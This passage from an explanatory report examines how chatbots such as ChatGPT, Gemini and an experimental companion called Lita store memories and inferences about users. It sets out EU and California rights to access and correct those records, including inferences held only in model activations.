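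| What can remain after the user deletes a chat | Saved memories made from it | Memories made from it | The same information in a connected app |

Connected apps make corrections harder because the product can find the old information again. In March 2026, Google said that users who wanted Gemini to forget something from a connected app should delete every chat that mentioned it and disconnect the app. A change inside the app, such as deleting an e-mail, might take days to affect Gemini.

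Labels that show where an answer came from can also be wrong. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini sometimes displays the "Your saved info" label by mistake. A user who sees the label may therefore delete a saved fact that didn't affect the answer.

### An audit of a companion's memory

A memory page can list its contents accurately and still give users a false idea of how the memory works. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, found this in Lita, an AI companion they built and ran for about a month with nine colleagues at a Japanese company. Lita kept facts about each user, observations about their habits, and a first-person account of how Lita itself had changed.

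When Lita recorded a new observation about a user's habits, the software was supposed to compare it with the existing ones. A match would raise the existing entry's confidence score, which started at 0.3, by 0.1. But the comparison split sentences at spaces and required at least three words in common, and the notes were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words. No observations matched, so every entry stayed at 0.3.

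The software could keep only three observations of each kind per user. Since all of them had the same confidence, it discarded the oldest when it reached that limit. It kept 106 of 402 observations overall, including 12 of 61 for the person who talked to Lita most and 10 of 15 for the person who talked to Lita least. The account of how Lita had changed had the same fault, but the store of facts worked.

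Participants didn't see any of this. On average, they rated Lita's understanding of their interests at the middle of the scale and its memory of earlier conversations somewhat higher. They could at any time list what Lita remembered about them, but the list didn't include what Lita had discarded. Ikeda had checked statements about Lita against a copy of its self-account four months before the audit revealed the fault.

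Ikeda and Ishikawa conclude that companies should report how many notes a system writes, merges and discards. Their study covers only one experimental companion, and they could not link participants' anonymous ratings to the logs, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini has a similar fault. But users of those products would find it just as hard to spot one from a memory page.

### Proposals to require editable memory

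Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, want regulators to require the kind of page these companies offer voluntarily. They examined 22 AI agents and identified six interface features that a regulator could make compulsory. One is memory that users can inspect, change, delete and add to, including characteristics the agent inferred about them. They also suggest rules on how many clicks it takes to reach the controls, so that companies can't hide them.

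A rule could keep companies from removing the controls for convenience or because a test showed that another design was more profitable. But Feng and colleagues also recommend starting with features that companies have little reason to provide on their own. All three major products already have memory pages, so by that standard requiring them is not the most urgent step. Requiring the pages to be complete would add more, because companies have less reason to show users everything. Feng and colleagues suggest having outside evaluators check that an interface behaves as it should, which for a memory page could mean comparing it with the notes the model receives.

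Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue more broadly that both sides should have access to the same records. If a customer disputes a denied loan, for example, the company can search years of conversations for evidence, while the customer has to rely on memory. Their paper is theoretical, but the example shows why customers may need the original conversations as well as the ability to edit a summary.

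### Access and correction in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people in the EU rights over their personal data, whatever settings a company offers. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the data a company processes about them. Article 16 entitles them to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, for instance with a supplementary statement. The company normally has one month to respond, which it can extend by two months for complex requests.

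The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, includes inferred data in the right of access, and its guidelines specifically mention the results of personalization. An EU user of ChatGPT can therefore request stored notes that the memory summary leaves out, unless an exception applies. "Don't mention this again" is not a substitute for correcting an incorrect note.

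These rules still apply if a company calls its note an opinion. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked to see the marked script. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the answers and the examiner's comments were personal data, because the term covers opinions and assessments that relate to a person through their content, purpose or effect.

The ruling also limits the right to correction. A candidate can't use it to replace wrong answers with right ones, because the script accurately records what the candidate knew on the day. But the record would be inaccurate if someone had mixed up two scripts, or if the written comments didn't reflect what the examiner thought. By analogy, a panel that shows "male" when the model represents the user as female is an inaccurate record of the model's representation. The ruling is harder to apply when the panel correctly shows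 the model's representation but that representation is wrong about the user.

In that case, the purpose of the data matters. If a product uses the entry to tailor answers to the user, a false entry defeats that purpose, so the user has a good argument for changing it. In *Deldits* (2025), about the gender recorded in an asylum register, the Court also judged accuracy by the authority's purpose in collecting the data. It allowed the authority to ask for reasonable evidence but not proof of surgery.

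Probabilities are harder to correct. EU regulators' guidelines on profiling give the example of a medical system that puts a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. This classification can be statistically correct even if the patient never becomes ill, but the patient can still add a statement, such as the result of a more detailed examination. Similarly, a user whom a model rates as 70% likely to have a middle income could add their actual income, even if the company maintained that 70% was a fair estimate.

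### Explanations and complaints

People in the EU can demand an explanation as well as their data when an automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might satisfy this, but just providing a mathematical formula would not. If a company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court has to weigh that claim against the person's right to an explanation.

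A developer could produce something close to this by removing one message and measuring how the model's answer changes. But most chatbot answers don't qualify as significant decisions. A bank that let a language model reject loan applications would probably have to explain the result, but a company whose chatbot recommended cheaper hotels probably wouldn't, even if the chatbot had guessed the user's income.

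Complaints about false chatbot output test whether a company can refuse to correct an error because doing so is technically difficult. In April 2024, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block information about the person. In March 2025, noyb filed a second complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian. ChatGPT had falsely said that he murdered two of his children, in a story that included his real home town and number of children.

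Both complaints concern what ChatGPT tells people about someone, rather than what it assumes about its user. But a company could also claim that correcting a user model is technically impossible. In a 2024 report on ChatGPT, a task force of EU regulators wrote that companies can't use technical impossibility to justify breaking the GDPR. Google's privacy page for Gemini has an entry on how people can ask Google to correct inaccurate data in Gemini's responses.

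### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not count as personal data for a company that has no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. This would probably make little difference to a chatbot with user accounts, because the company can easily connect its guesses about a user with their account. It could matter more for people who use a chatbot without logging in.

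The proposal would also let companies refuse access requests, or charge for them, when people abuse them for purposes other than protecting their data. Depending on how courts interpret this, a company might refuse or charge a journalist who requests their own data to investigate bias. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition of personal data. The existing definition remains in force unless Parliament and the Council agree to change it.

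Privacy rules may also affect where companies offer personalization. In July 2026, Google's *Personal Intelligence* page, which describes how Gemini uses data from other Google apps, excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. Google gave no reason on the page, so privacy law is only a plausible explanation.

### Inferences in California

The California Consumer Privacy Act counts an inference as personal information if a company draws it from other personal information to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behavior, attitudes or abilities. In March 2022, the state's attorney general concluded that people can demand to see such inferences even if the company generated them internally. The company may be able to keep its method secret, but it still has to disclose the inference.

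The opinion doesn't bind courts, though they generally give such opinions considerable weight. It also doesn't cover every inference. If a shop works out a customer's full postal code only to deliver a parcel, it hasn't created a profile. If a chatbot guesses that a user has little money and uses that guess to choose hotels, the guess looks much more like part of a profile.

Californians can ask a company to correct inaccurate personal information it maintains about them. Their right to delete is narrower because it covers only information the company collected from them. A company could argue that this excludes its own inferences, so users may find it easier to get a wrong inference corrected than to get an accurate one deleted.

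Since 2025, the law has also recognized that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, including AI systems that can output it. Lawmakers were probably thinking of training data, but the wording makes it harder to argue that information is exempt merely because it consists of numbers inside a model.

Separate California rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, and companies already using such systems have until January 1, 2027, to comply with the main duties. People will be able to get an explanation of a decision about them and, with some exceptions, opt out. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in decisions about finance, housing, education, employment or health care, so they cover a landlord who lets a model choose tenants but not an ordinary chat.

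### Whether a guess in activations is personal data

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for flights to Hawaii. The model infers from the wording that the user has little money, leaves out direct flights, and saves nothing about income to memory. No court seems to have decided whether the user has a right to see and correct that inference.

The GDPR's definition favors the user. It doesn't require data to exist for a minimum time, and it counts using data as processing, as well as storing it. The model's guess about the user relates to an identifiable account holder and affects the answer that person gets, which fits the test in *Nowak*. If a probe can read the guess, the company can hardly argue that the model's internal numbers contain no information about the user.

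The European Data Protection Board used similar reasoning in a December 2024 opinion on AI models. It concluded that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, by means someone is reasonably likely to use, is insignificant. The opinion concerns the model's permanent parameters and the people whose data was used in training, so it applies to activations only by analogy. But under the opinion, information can still be personal after a model has turned it into numbers. Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a different view of stored models a few months earlier, although it accepted that people have rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

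Companies can reply that activations are steps in a calculation and that nobody has recorded a conclusion about income. On this view, the label "low income" exists only after someone trains a probe and runs it. The right of access covers data a company has, and arguably doesn't oblige it to carry out a new analysis. In *YS* (2014), the Court of Justice ruled that the legal analysis in a residence permit file was not itself personal data, although it used personal data about the applicant. A company could describe activations as a similar analysis.

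The comparison isn't very convincing, because the analysis in *YS* applied the law to facts about the applicant, whereas a guess about income is a supposed fact about the user. The objection about probes is stronger, because activations can carry information that the model never uses. If every attribute that a good enough probe could detect counted as an entry, a company would have to disclose a very long list of information that played no part in the model's answers. Limiting the right to guesses that demonstrably affect the answers would avoid this, and a developer can use steering to test whether a guess has an effect.

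Even if the guess is personal data, the right to see it may be useless because the guess could be gone before the company replies. A model writes its answer in seconds, and the company has a month to respond to a request. Under the GDPR's preamble, companies should not keep data solely to answer possible requests. In its access guidelines, the European Data Protection Board expects companies to respond faster when they will soon delete the data, but few requests could arrive while a model is still writing.

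A company may still be able to recover the model's guess about a user after the model has replied. Some providers keep parts of the calculation for minutes or hours so that the next message takes less computation to process. If the company still has the conversation and the same version of the model, it can also run the text again and get nearly the same activations. A user could argue that the company therefore still has the information. The company could answer that rerunning the text would be a new calculation. The dispute then depends on whether access includes analyses that a company could easily run.

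Correction is also difficult because no entry remains to change once the model has finished its answer. Steering could change the guess in the next answer, but it often changes other attributes too. A user might get more from asking the company to add a statement of their actual income to the context, which resembles the supplementary statement in Article 16.

A guess that affects an answer probably is personal data under EU law, but users have few practical ways to demand a copy of it. Users in California seem to have a weaker case. The right to correct there covers information that a company "maintains", and the attorney general's opinion concerned inferences that a business holds. A guess that lasts a few seconds may not fit either description.

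### Once the model writes it down

The law is much clearer if the software then adds "probably has a low income" to the user's stored memory, because the company now holds a readable statement, linked to an account, that it will use again. An EU user can request a copy of the note and have it corrected. If the company has passed the note to another business, it generally has to tell that business about the correction. Under California law, the note is an inference in a profile.

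These rights apply equally when the note is a guess, and they can be stronger when it concerns a sensitive subject. In a 2022 case about publishing the name of an official's partner, the Court of Justice held that data can receive special protection if it indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation. A note that a user "probably attends a mosque" could therefore need stronger legal grounds than a note about favorite films, even if the user never stated a religion.

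Current law may give companies a reason not to record what their models infer about users. A developer could instruct a model not to store guesses about income, which would make the memory page look more respectful of privacy. The model could still make the same guess in every conversation and base hotel recommendations on it, but users would have no note to request or correct. American patients face a similar limit. They can demand their medical records and ask for amendments, but these rights cover only what a doctor wrote down.

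| Form of the user model | Who can see it | Who can correct it | What users can legally demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the context | Users can see their own messages and files; the company can also see any instructions and background it added | Users can add or edit messages; only the company can change what it added | In the EU, a copy of the personal data and correction of errors while the company keeps it; in California, similar rights over personal information that the company keeps |
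| Stored memory | The company, and users through a page that may be incomplete | Users, through the page or in the chat, and the company | In the EU, a copy that includes notes missing from the page, and correction or an added statement; in California, disclosure and correction, including of inferences in a profile |
| Activations | The company, or anyone running an open model, with a probe or decoder | The company, or anyone running an open model, by steering; other users can only state the truth and hope that the model uses it | Unsettled: in the EU, there is a good argument for access and correction but little time to use it; in California, the argument is weaker unless the company keeps the inference |
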